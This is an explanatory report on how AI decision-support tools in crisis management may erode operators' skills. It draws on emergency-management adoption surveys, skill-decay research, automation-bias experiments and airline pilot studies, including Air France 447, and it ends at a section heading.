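# Deskilling and operator dependency when AI decision support enters crisis management

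## What do crisis managers do, and what is AI now doing for them?

Crisis management is the work of preparing a community for disasters, directing the response when one comes and organising the recovery afterwards. Americans usually call it emergency management, while European governments tend to say civil protection. Forecasters, call-takers, fire crews, hospitals, utilities and charities each do part of the work, and a small public office tries to coordinate them. Many of these people have recently begun to use or try out AI decision-support tools, which is software that supplies forecasts, analysis, plans or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. People who work this way may lose the skills they would need when the tool is wrong or unavailable. This is an old concern about automation but a fairly new one in crisis management, and understanding it requires some idea of what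 those skills are.

### One flood, five jobs

Suppose heavy rain falls overnight on the hills above a river town of 40,000 people. A forecaster at the regional river service is the first to see the flood risk. She has rain gauges, radar, river levels and a model that uses rainfall to predict the river's peak at the town bridge, and these sources rarely agree. Tonight an upstream gauge shows the river barely rising, although radar shows two hours of heavy rain above it. Either the water has gone somewhere else or a branch has jammed the gauge. She has to judge which sources to trust, and that depends largely on knowing how particular instruments fail.

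By three in the morning, people are calling the emergency number. A call-taker has perhaps a minute to find out where a frightened caller is and what the danger is, and the caller may not speak his language. He too has to judge how reliable each caller is, and the priority he gives each call affects who gets the first boat.

The calls and the forecast both reach the duty officer, who is on call for the town's emergency operations centre, where an authority coordinates information, resources and decisions in a crisis. She has to work out which streets are under water, who is in danger, and how both will change in the next three hours. Practitioners call this situational awareness. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops that the American policy programme Aspen Digital held with emergency managers and other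 experts. The managers most often named situational awareness as their greatest challenge, and one spoke of having to "filter through a lot of white noise" to find what mattered.

A planner at the next desk writes the plan for the coming shift. The town has six boats and one shelter, so his skill is allocating scarce resources, which means deciding who waits. Out at the flood bank, the incident commander has crews stacking sandbags on a wall that may not hold. If he pulls them back, he will probably lose the street, and if he leaves them there, he may lose the crews. Nothing he could learn in the next ten minutes will settle it. His is the clearest case of deciding under uncertainty, though everyone else in the story has been doing some of it all night.

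### What the tools do

Companies now sell AI software for nearly every part of this work. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed the American market. It divided emergency management into 45 task areas and, between October 2025 and March 2026, found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies, with at least nine products for every area. About 53% of the products are for disaster response, 36% for recovery and 12% for preparedness. More than three-quarters of the response products are for situational awareness or for coordinating an incident and supporting operational decisions, which are the work of the duty officer and the planner. About half of all the products were specialist tools or had some record of use in disasters. Most of the rest were general business software that an agency might adapt.

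Jensen and colleagues counted the products on offer but did not observe which ones agencies use or how well they perform. They worked from public sources and searched partly with language models, which favours companies with a strong online presence.

The tools people use from day to day seem to be more ordinary. In the Aspen Digital workshops, the most common example was the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants used these models for research, note-taking, translation, summaries, exercise scenarios and incident action plans (the planner's document for the next shift). One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. More advanced tools, such as software that interprets images or detects incidents, turned up mainly in state agencies, large cities and counties, and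 national charities. Greenberg and Anderson drew on 49 participants from 37 organisations, so their account is good evidence of the kinds of use but not of how common each one is.

Some of those participants, or their staff, were using personal accounts. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) treats such informal use as a sign of both risk and unmet demand. Informal use also means an agency may not know how much its people rely on a model.

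Call-takers have a different set of tools. The European Emergency Number Association, EENA, ran pilots with emergency call centres in eight countries, as EENA (2024) reported at their close. Most of the projects turned speech into text, translated it or supported decisions, according to EENA's *Artificial intelligence handbook* (2026), which also describes three Italian systems that go further:

- Tuscany's emergency call centre uses a statistical model of past call volumes. When live calls depart from the expected pattern the system raises a warning and, because it has the callers' locations, shows where. In the flood, that might be a cluster of calls from one low-lying street.
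- Lombardy's ambulance service uses AI to work out the smallest number of vehicles that can cover its scheduled patient journeys. This is allocation of scarce resources, although of the routine kind.
- Valle d'Aosta's ambulance service has a language model that gives paramedics and doctors a second opinion during a rescue. The service also uses it to train them, with simulated emergencies and feedback on their answers, so the same tool could in principle weaken a skill or build one.

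The Finnish company ICEYE can observe the ground through cloud and darkness with satellite radar, and uses AI to turn the images into information about flooding, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *AI as a new frontier in disaster risk management*, a survey of projects by the European Union's civil protection network. The incident commander appears less in these accounts. One of the EU projects, CARMA, is still developing ground robots to work beside first responders.

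### How widely agencies have adopted them

The best figures are American, and they measure access to AI. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) asked agencies which technologies they had or could borrow. Some AI resource was available to 23% of local agencies and 58% of state agencies, but only 11% at each level had one in-house. Among local agencies, 52% of those serving more than 500,000 people had access, compared with 20% of those serving fewer than 50,000. In addition, 22% of local respondents did not know whether they had access, which suggests that few of them were using AI much.

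Just under a quarter of local agencies took part in the same study, according to IAEM's summary (2025), and the figures are now well over a year old. Jensen and colleagues, who relied on them, acknowledge that access may have risen since, but still judge that most state and local offices are at the earliest stages of adopting AI.

Figures for dispatch rooms are weaker. A 2026 survey of 1,975 American public safety workers, announced in Elizabethton Star's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, found that 23% used AI at work daily and that half of agencies had no AI policy. Its sample mixed dispatchers with police, prison staff, and fire and ambulance crews, so the 23% is not a reliable estimate for dispatchers alone. (Argonne's figure for local access is also 23%, but this is a coincidence.) Carbyne's *From Pressure to Progress* (2025) reports that 86% of 1,379 respondents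 were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking. Carbyne ran the survey jointly with NENA, the American 911 association, according to NENA's *ICYMI* (2025), but it sells emergency-call software and so has an interest in the result. The 86% also doesn't show how many respondents have such a tool. Some individual centres are adopting AI. Fairfax County in Virginia, for example, is introducing live transcription and translation, according to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

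The evidence for Europe is descriptive. EENA (2025) judged that AI had not yet had a major impact on emergency communications. Bavaria's state government said in a document of the state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag) that it did not yet supply its dispatch centres with any AI system, although planners in Munich were considering one. The European Commission's civil protection department wrote in a newsletter of the UCP Knowledge Network (2025) that many promising innovations had yet to reach public authorities. The network also surveyed projects and found many tools stuck at the pilot stage, which it blamed on procurement rules, certification and short funding cycles.

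This evidence suggests that most crisis managers either have no AI tool or use a general language model for desk work. Few operations centres can have used a specialist tool daily for long, which is one reason there is so little direct evidence of skill loss among their staff.

### One mistake and its possible causes

Now suppose the town's operations centre has a tool that reads the river gauges and predicts the peak at the bridge. The riverside streets flood at 4.5 metres. The tool predicts a peak of 4.1 metres because of the jammed gauge, but the true peak will be 4.9. The forecaster has warned in a bulletin that the upstream gauge may be faulty. The duty officer does not order an evacuation, and people's bedrooms flood. Her mistake could have come about in quite different ways.

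A person can over-trust a tool on the first day of using it, without having lost any skill. Suppose the tool arrived that morning. The officer has twenty years of experience, but she is busy and the number on the screen looks exact, so she never opens the bulletin. This is automation bias, which means following a tool's output instead of checking for oneself, either by acting on a wrong output or by missing what the tool did not flag. Without the tool, she would have read the bulletin and called someone upstream.

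Or perhaps the tool has been in use for six years and has nearly always been right. This time she does read the bulletin. She used to be able to check a faulty gauge against the radar and roughly estimate the peak herself, but the tool has been doing that for her, and now she gets it wrong. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a tool has taken over the work that used it. Telling her to be more sceptical of the tool would not help much, since she was already sceptical and still got the answer wrong.

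Her successor joined after the tool was introduced. He reads the bulletin and understands that something is wrong, but he does not know how to estimate a peak by hand because nobody ever needed him to. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which a person would have learned it. Refresher courses are meant for people who once had the skill, and he never did.

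Operator dependency means that a person or organisation cannot do a task to an acceptable standard without the tool, whatever the reason. The town's staff may have lost the skill or never had it. They may also be skilled but too few, if the town cut its night shift from three people to one when the software came in. Some dependency is harmless or even sensible. No one in the town could ever have mapped a flooded valley in the dark, so no one loses a skill by relying on radar satellites to do it.

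Skills also fade without AI. Skill decay is the decline in a trained skill over a period without practice, whatever the cause. An officer who last worked a flood eight years ago will be rusty with or without software. In an example unrelated to AI, one emergency manager in the Aspen Digital workshops said that his jurisdiction had been ready for a particular incident only because somebody had built the capability years before. He said staff no longer trained on it as they once had, and those who understood it dated from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago". To attribute a loss of skill to a tool, researchers have to compare the unaided performance of its users (how well they do the task without it) with that of similar people who have had as little practice and no tool. Such comparisons are hard to arrange in crisis management.

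### What sets crisis work apart

The main reason is that disasters are rare. Local agencies told Argonne National Laboratory that responding to events takes 15% of their staff time on average, against 42% for preparedness. Yet more than half of the AI products in the RAND count serve response. Staff make up for the lack of practice during preparedness, by writing plans and running exercises, and language models are coming into use for this work. "The plan is nothing, planning is everything," one participant told Aspen Digital, and others explained that partner agencies get to know one another by working on a plan. An office that has a model draft its flood plan may miss the benefit of planning, depending on what its staff do with the draft.

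Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* finds that AI performs best on standardised, data-heavy tasks of the sort found in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. People also get the most practice in these disasters, so both perform worse in unfamiliar ones.

Most agencies are also very small. Argonne National Laboratory found that 57% of local agencies have at most one full-time employee and 22% have no permanent staff. In places with fewer than 50,000 people, like the town in the example, the share with one or none is 73%, so the duty officer and the planner are probably the same person. The smallest offices also tend to have the least practice. Agencies with 24 or fewer hazard events in ten years averaged 2.0 permanent staff, while those with more than 77 averaged 5.3. An emergency manager who works alone has no colleague to question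 the number on the screen and nobody to pass a skill on to. But an office with no permanent staff may have little skill to lose, and a tool that gives it a passable plan could be a clear gain even if the office comes to depend on it.

In a crisis, checking a forecast takes time needed to act on it. An analyst who doubts a flood forecast on a quiet afternoon can rebuild it from the raw readings, but a duty officer with forty minutes before the water arrives has to choose between checking the forecast and waking residents.

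A flood forecaster learns by noon whether the river peaked at 4.1 or 4.9 metres, but the duty officer often learns much less about whether her decision was right. If she evacuates three hundred households and the water stops at the kerb, she may have been wrong, or she may have made a sound decision given what she knew. If she doesn't evacuate them and no flood comes, it will look like good judgement even if it was luck. People learn slowly from feedback like that, and they are slow to notice when they or their tools have got worse.

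All of this applies more to some of the five jobs than to others. A call-taker handles real emergencies on every shift and hears quickly about many of his mistakes, while a duty officer may handle only one serious flood in her career. The call-taker's working conditions are therefore closer to those of a pilot or a hospital doctor, and findings from those professions probably apply better to him than to anyone in the operations centre.

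## How does relying on a decision aid weaken a skill?

Suppose the planner in the river town gets software that drafts the plan for the coming shift. Its drafts work well for ordinary floods, so he uses them and writes a plan himself only when the draft is obviously useless. Because he gets less practice, he takes longer to remember which road to the shelter floods first when he does have to write a plan, and he makes mistakes he would not have made before. He notices this, trusts himself a little less, and accepts the next doubtful draft more readily, so he gets even less practice.

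The evidence is stronger for some links in this loop than for others. The loop begins with cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to an outside aid. Offloading reduces practice almost by definition, at least if checking a draft exercises less of the skill than writing one. Research in the psychology of training has firmly established that skills fade without practice. The rest of the loop, from a weaker skill to lower confidence and then to heavier reliance, is more of a hypothesis. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue that people who keep delegating become less able to judge a situation for themselves, and that some lose confidence in their own expertise and rely on the AI's conclusions. They built this model from other people's research and did not test it.

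Some indirect evidence fits the model. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study of military doctors returning from deployment. Doctors who had encountered a procedure less often while away tended to feel less confident about performing it, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But these doctors lost practice because they were deployed, not because they relied on a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on critical thinking, apparently because they offloaded more of their thinking. It could also be that people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

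A planner's lower confidence may also accurately reflect a decline in his skill. If the tool is now better than he is, relying on it more is sensible until it fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before today's AI, Bainbridge (1983) described this worry in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and people stayed on to watch. She argued that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but they have lost the everyday work that kept them able to do so.

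She gave the example of moving a process to a new setting. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. By the time he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual.

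Few people in an operations centre operate equipment by hand, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge matter more there than her points about manual skill. She argued that how efficiently people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it, and that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. The first claim predicts deskilling and the second predicts never-skilling. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She did not think classroom teaching would replace those skills, because people taught theory without practical exercises understand and remember little of it.

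A decision-support tool is a milder case, since the person still decides. Bainbridge thought that a person who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also cited a study in which the whole system performed worse with a computer aid, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A duty officer who works everything out first to stay in practice would face the same extra load, and she may not have time for it in a flood.

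Bainbridge's paper is five pages of argument, with little data of its own. For an operations centre, its weakest point may be the assumption that easy cases prepare people for hard ones. Planning for a routine flood exercises a planner's knowledge of roads, boats and neighbouring agencies, all of which he will need in an unusual flood, but it gives him little practice at recognising that a flood is unusual. So a planner who loses the routine cases probably loses some of what he needs for the hard ones, but we can't tell how much from the argument alone.

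Workers do not always accept losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### How fast skills fade

Psychologists have measured skill decay for more than a century. Tatel describes an early experiment in which a researcher called Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and others who experimented on themselves generally performed below their old level when they resumed, but relearned faster than they had first learned. If the same holds for planning, a duty officer who has lost the skill should relearn it faster than a successor who never had it could learn it.

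The standard reference is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that pooled 178 results from about fifty articles. Each result compares people's performance just after training with their performance after a gap without practice. There was almost no loss within a day, but the average loss over gaps of all lengths was 0.95 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. For gaps of more than a year, the figure in the abstract is 1.4, which would take an average trainee down to about the 8th percentile of the group as it had performed at the end of training.

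That last figure is weakly supported. Only three of the 178 results covered more than a year, and the detailed results give the loss as 1.27. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88% of the data came from laboratories. The loss also didn't rise steadily with time. It was larger after one to two weeks (1.52) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because different studies used different tasks.

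The kind of task made a clear difference:

| Kind of task | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.75 |
| Cognitive (problem solving, decisions) | 1.15 |
| Closed (fixed steps with a clear end, such as a preflight check) | 0.71 |
| Open (continuous, such as tracking or problem solving) | 1.04 |
| Scored on speed | 0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | 1.00 |

Most work in an operations centre is cognitive, so the skill loss shown in the table's second row is a concern there. Arthur and colleagues named disaster teams among the people who train for skills they may not use for long periods. But they left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, so an officer who thinks through last year's flood may keep more of her skill than the table suggests.

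Studies disagree on whether skill fades faster for open or closed tasks. Arthur and colleagues expected skill at open tasks to last longer but found the reverse. They suspected that the comparison was lopsided, since 85 of their 109 cognitive results came from open tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also finds that skill fades more for mentally demanding tasks, but it finds more fading for closed tasks than for open ones. Tatel found no difference between them in the loss of accuracy. The research therefore does not settle whether a duty officer would first forget how to follow the checklist for opening the centre or how to share out boats with no fixed procedure.

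Tatel pooled far more data, 1,352 results from 457 sources, including many newer medical studies with longer gaps. He counted only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube, and called these procedural. Following a written procedure counted only if people had to carry it out physically. Losses in accuracy grew by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and losses in speed by about 0.06. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

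Tatel also cites a study closer to emergency work, in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

### Six duty officers and a planning tool

An authority larger than the river town might open its operations centre for twelve incidents a year. If six duty officers share the incidents equally and whoever is on duty writes the plan, each officer writes one plan every six months. If the authority then buys a planning tool that produces three out of every four plans, the officers write only three a year by hand between them, so each officer writes one every two years.

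Officers write a plan by hand every two years on average, but some will go longer. If the plans the tool cannot handle occur at random, an officer has about an 18% chance of writing none by hand in three years, because the tool would have to handle six plans in a row (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18). On a rota of six, about one officer would be expected to go three years without writing a plan by hand.

Tatel's model predicts that a skill measured by accuracy will decline by 0.72 standard deviations after six months and 2.12 after two years. Someone who was average at the end of training would fall to about the 24th percentile of newly trained people after six months and to about the 2nd after two years.

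The officers' actual loss may differ from this estimate, because the model fits a straight line to data in which only 14 of 493 gaps are longer than a year. The model also describes physical skills, whereas planning is mostly cognitive, and Arthur and colleagues' figures suggest that this would make the loss larger.

Other factors would make the loss of skill smaller. Over the two years, the officers still read and correct the tool's drafts and take part in exercises. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had occasional chances to perform a skill, and that it faded more slowly on real tasks than on laboratory ones. The participants in these studies had also mostly just learned the skill, whereas some duty officers have twenty years of experience. Earlier reviewers thought that continuing to practise a skill after first mastering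 it was the best protection against decay, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to test this properly. The tool is therefore likely to weaken a veteran's skills less than those of a colleague who joined the year before it arrived.

The rota lengthens the gap more than the tool does. One officer handling all twelve incidents would write a plan every month. Sharing them among six officers makes the gap six times as long, and the tool makes it four times as long again. Even before the authority bought the software, its officers went six months between plans, and by then people in the published meta-analysis had lost nearly half of their gains in accuracy. If an officer writes a poor plan after the tool arrives, the rota may be partly to blame, because it already gave her too little practice. Exercises could shorten the gap if officers wrote the plans without the tool.

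### Mistakes people make with their skills intact

None of this explains why the experienced duty officer never opened the bulletin on the first morning the tool was in use, and refresher training in the task might not have helped her.

Automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a tool that is usually right, takes time to develop. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long period. She also cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not matter much to a duty officer, who only looks at a forecast now and then. A long good record matters more,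 because people are least likely to check the flood tool after it has been right for six years.

Bainbridge's argument also implies that if an authority brought in the tool because it forecasts better than the staff, the staff have no good way of telling which of its forecasts to reject, however closely they monitor it. They can judge whether a forecast looks acceptable, but a forecast of 4.1 metres would look acceptable even if the true peak were going to be 4.9 metres.

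Automation bias can appear at the first decision. Bengio and colleagues report it in aviation and monitoring tasks, and cite a large experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*. The researchers recruited 2,784 Americans through an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some of the figures were wrong. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

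Participants who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. The bonus made no consistent difference. Deskilling cannot explain the result, because participants checked only ten items and had no time to lose a skill. In an operations centre, rejecting a suggestion also takes more effort than accepting one, since the duty officer can accept a forecast at a glance but has to make phone calls and do her own estimate to reject it.

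The third problem is loss of situational awareness. Bainbridge described how operators in control of a process keep its current state in mind, remembering the predictions and decisions they have made from the readings more than the readings themselves. This awareness takes time to build, so operators on manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks this awareness and must act on very little information. In the flood, an officer who has been approving the tool's plans all night might know where the six boats are without knowing that the tool nearly sent two of them elsewhere, or why. She could be an excellent planner and still not understand the situation well enough to plan for the first twenty minutes after the tool fails. Unlike a lost skill, situational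 awareness can be recovered within the shift.

### Are experts less easily led?

Beck and colleagues tested members of the public on an unfamiliar task, which may exaggerate the bias to expect from a duty officer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their advice. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine gave experts a task resembling their real work, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such tasks.

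This is encouraging for crisis managers, but only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts for whom the system was intended, so the comparison rests on few studies. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, which is harder than classifying something already in front of them. Predicting a river's peak and deciding at midnight whether a street will need evacuating at 3 a.m. are both tasks of this kind. A flood forecaster may therefore be more open to bias than a doctor checking a scan, even though both are experts doing their own jobs.

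The reason experts do better also matters. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the crowdworkers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly and wanted to finish quickly. If so, duty officers would probably stay fairly careful however long they use a tool, because they answer for the result. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment counts a little against this explanation, although a small payment is very different from responsibility for people's safety. Experts may instead catch errors because they know the subject. In that case, their resistance to automation bias would weaken as their skill faded, and a new recruit who had always worked with the tool might never develop it. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of different people, so their survey can't show whether the same expert becomes easier to mislead after years with a tool.

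## What has automation done to pilots' skills?

Aviation has unusually good measurements of what professionals can still do unaided, because airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and researchers can safely take it away from them in a flight simulator. The three relevant aids are the autopilot, which moves the controls; the flight director, which shows on the display which way to steer but leaves the steering to the pilot; and the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it.

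### Sixteen pilots without their aids

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots from American airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All had practised flying by hand on basic instruments during their original training, but only two still did so even occasionally.

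Most of the pilots could still fly on basic instruments. While descending towards the airport this way, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48. With the autopilot flying, they missed the speed in 4 of 48, a difference too small to rule out chance. Their worst result came with partial automation. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 on basic instruments.

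The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons on the ground, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. Most of the serious errors came afterwards. Four pilots did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misplaced the point where they should abandon the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

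Finally, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument faults, then introduced the faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing it lists.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
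| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The altimeter fault resembles the jammed river gauge in the flood example. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, and a correct altimeter was within view, but five did not look at it and all five left their altitude. These pilots were ignoring the flight director and following the faulty altimeter, so too much trust in automation does not explain their error. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

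The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but inattentive people might navigate badly even if they had never used automation. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

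### Recent practice counts for more than experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-cost airline. Straight after their annual licence check, they flew a simulated approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak, although all had just passed the check.

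Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month flew better, most clearly in how steadily they held their airspeed. The correlation for airspeed was 0.44, which means that recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Total flying hours did not predict how well they flew. Hand-flying earlier in a career affected how pilots moved the controls but not how accurately they flew. Ebbatson tested dozens of such relationships, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance.

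Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because pilots often choose when to fly by hand, and good pilots may do so more often. Several pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because they might stray outside the permitted limits if they switched the automation off, but their skills would decay if they left it on.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) largely avoids this problem, because an airline's schedule determines how often its pilots land. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. Those on short-haul routes had made 16 or 17 landings in the past month, and those on long-haul routes two or three. The long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers. In the test scenario, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty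 wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or years since flight school.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues), an earlier paper from the same group and probably on some of the same pilots, found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for keeping a licence, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently did not make up for the captains' lack of everyday practice. However, the captains' last two sessions had dealt more with decisions and the first officers' more with hand-flying. The captains were also about twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, acknowledge that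 the type of aircraft may have affected the comparison, although Airbus designed the two types to handle alike.

Automation may not explain all of this. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because their flights are long and they make few landings, which would be true even without an autopilot. The duty officers' rota in the planning example had the same effect. In 1995, Veillette made a more direct comparison between pilots used to automated flight decks and pilots used to conventional ones. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots used to automation strayed significantly further when flying by hand.

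Pilots may not judge their own skills accurately. In Ebbatson's study, 77% thought automation had weakened their hand-flying. But in a 2008 study by Gillen, described by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, pilots rated their skills higher than their simulator performance justified. A duty officer who is sure she could manage without the flood tool may also be overestimating her skills.

### Do thinking skills fade faster?

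Casner and colleagues partly repeated a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The trainees kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but they became much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Under American rules, which reflect a similar difference, a pilot flying by sight without passengers can go almost two years without flying, while a pilot who flies on instruments can go only six months.

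The meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues also found larger losses for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, so three kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. But Haslbeck and Hoermann found clear losses in manual skill too, perhaps because they measured small deviations, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. Neither Haslbeck and Hoermann nor Ebbatson measured navigation or diagnosis separately, so their work cannot confirm that cognitive skills decline more than manual ones.

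Differences in practice may also explain part of the gap between hand-flying and navigation skills. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes practised hand-flying with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but none of them ever navigated by beacon.

The contrast matters for crisis management because hardly anyone in an operations centre has a manual skill to fall back on. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of a flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work", and so is knowing where six boats are and which street will flood next. The beacon exercise suggests that when a planning tool fails, the officer might remember how to fill in the forms and call the boat crews, yet lose track of which crew is due back and which households she has promised a boat. No one has tested this on duty officers, but a centre that checked only whether its staff remembered the procedure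 could miss this problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board while its captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

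The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and within a minute was outside the range in which it could fly. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but neither he nor the co-pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

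The crash looks more like a case of never-skilling than deskilling, although people often cite it as proof that automation had eroded pilots' skills. The BEA did find failings of skill, and it thought that a better grasp of how aircraft behave at high altitude could have helped the co-pilots considerably. But they had never had much chance to acquire it. Airline crews did not fly by hand at cruising altitude, and these two had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and when they expected the warning.

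There were other causes too. The BEA thought the surprise made it harder for the crew to diagnose the problem and work as a team, and training had not prepared them for that, because pilots in the simulator more or less knew which failures were coming. The cockpit design made things worse. None of the many messages on the screen identified the airspeed readings as the problem. The flight director's guidance bars vanished and came back several times, which made them look trustworthy, and the stall warning kept stopping and starting. The captain had also left the cockpit without formally saying who was in charge.

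Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, and the BEA thought another crew might well have failed to react to the first warning on flight 447. In Casner's experiment, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times when all their airspeed readings went wrong. These findings count against blaming the accident on an unusual decline in the two pilots' skills. But a single accident, with no comparable crew that had practised more, can't show how much each cause contributed.

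Courts have since disagreed about who was legally responsible. A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court found both guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reported. Both companies have denied the charges, and the legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The appeal ruling holds the organisations that built and ran the system responsible, which is relevant to cases where a duty officer follows a bad forecast.

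### Advice to fly by hand

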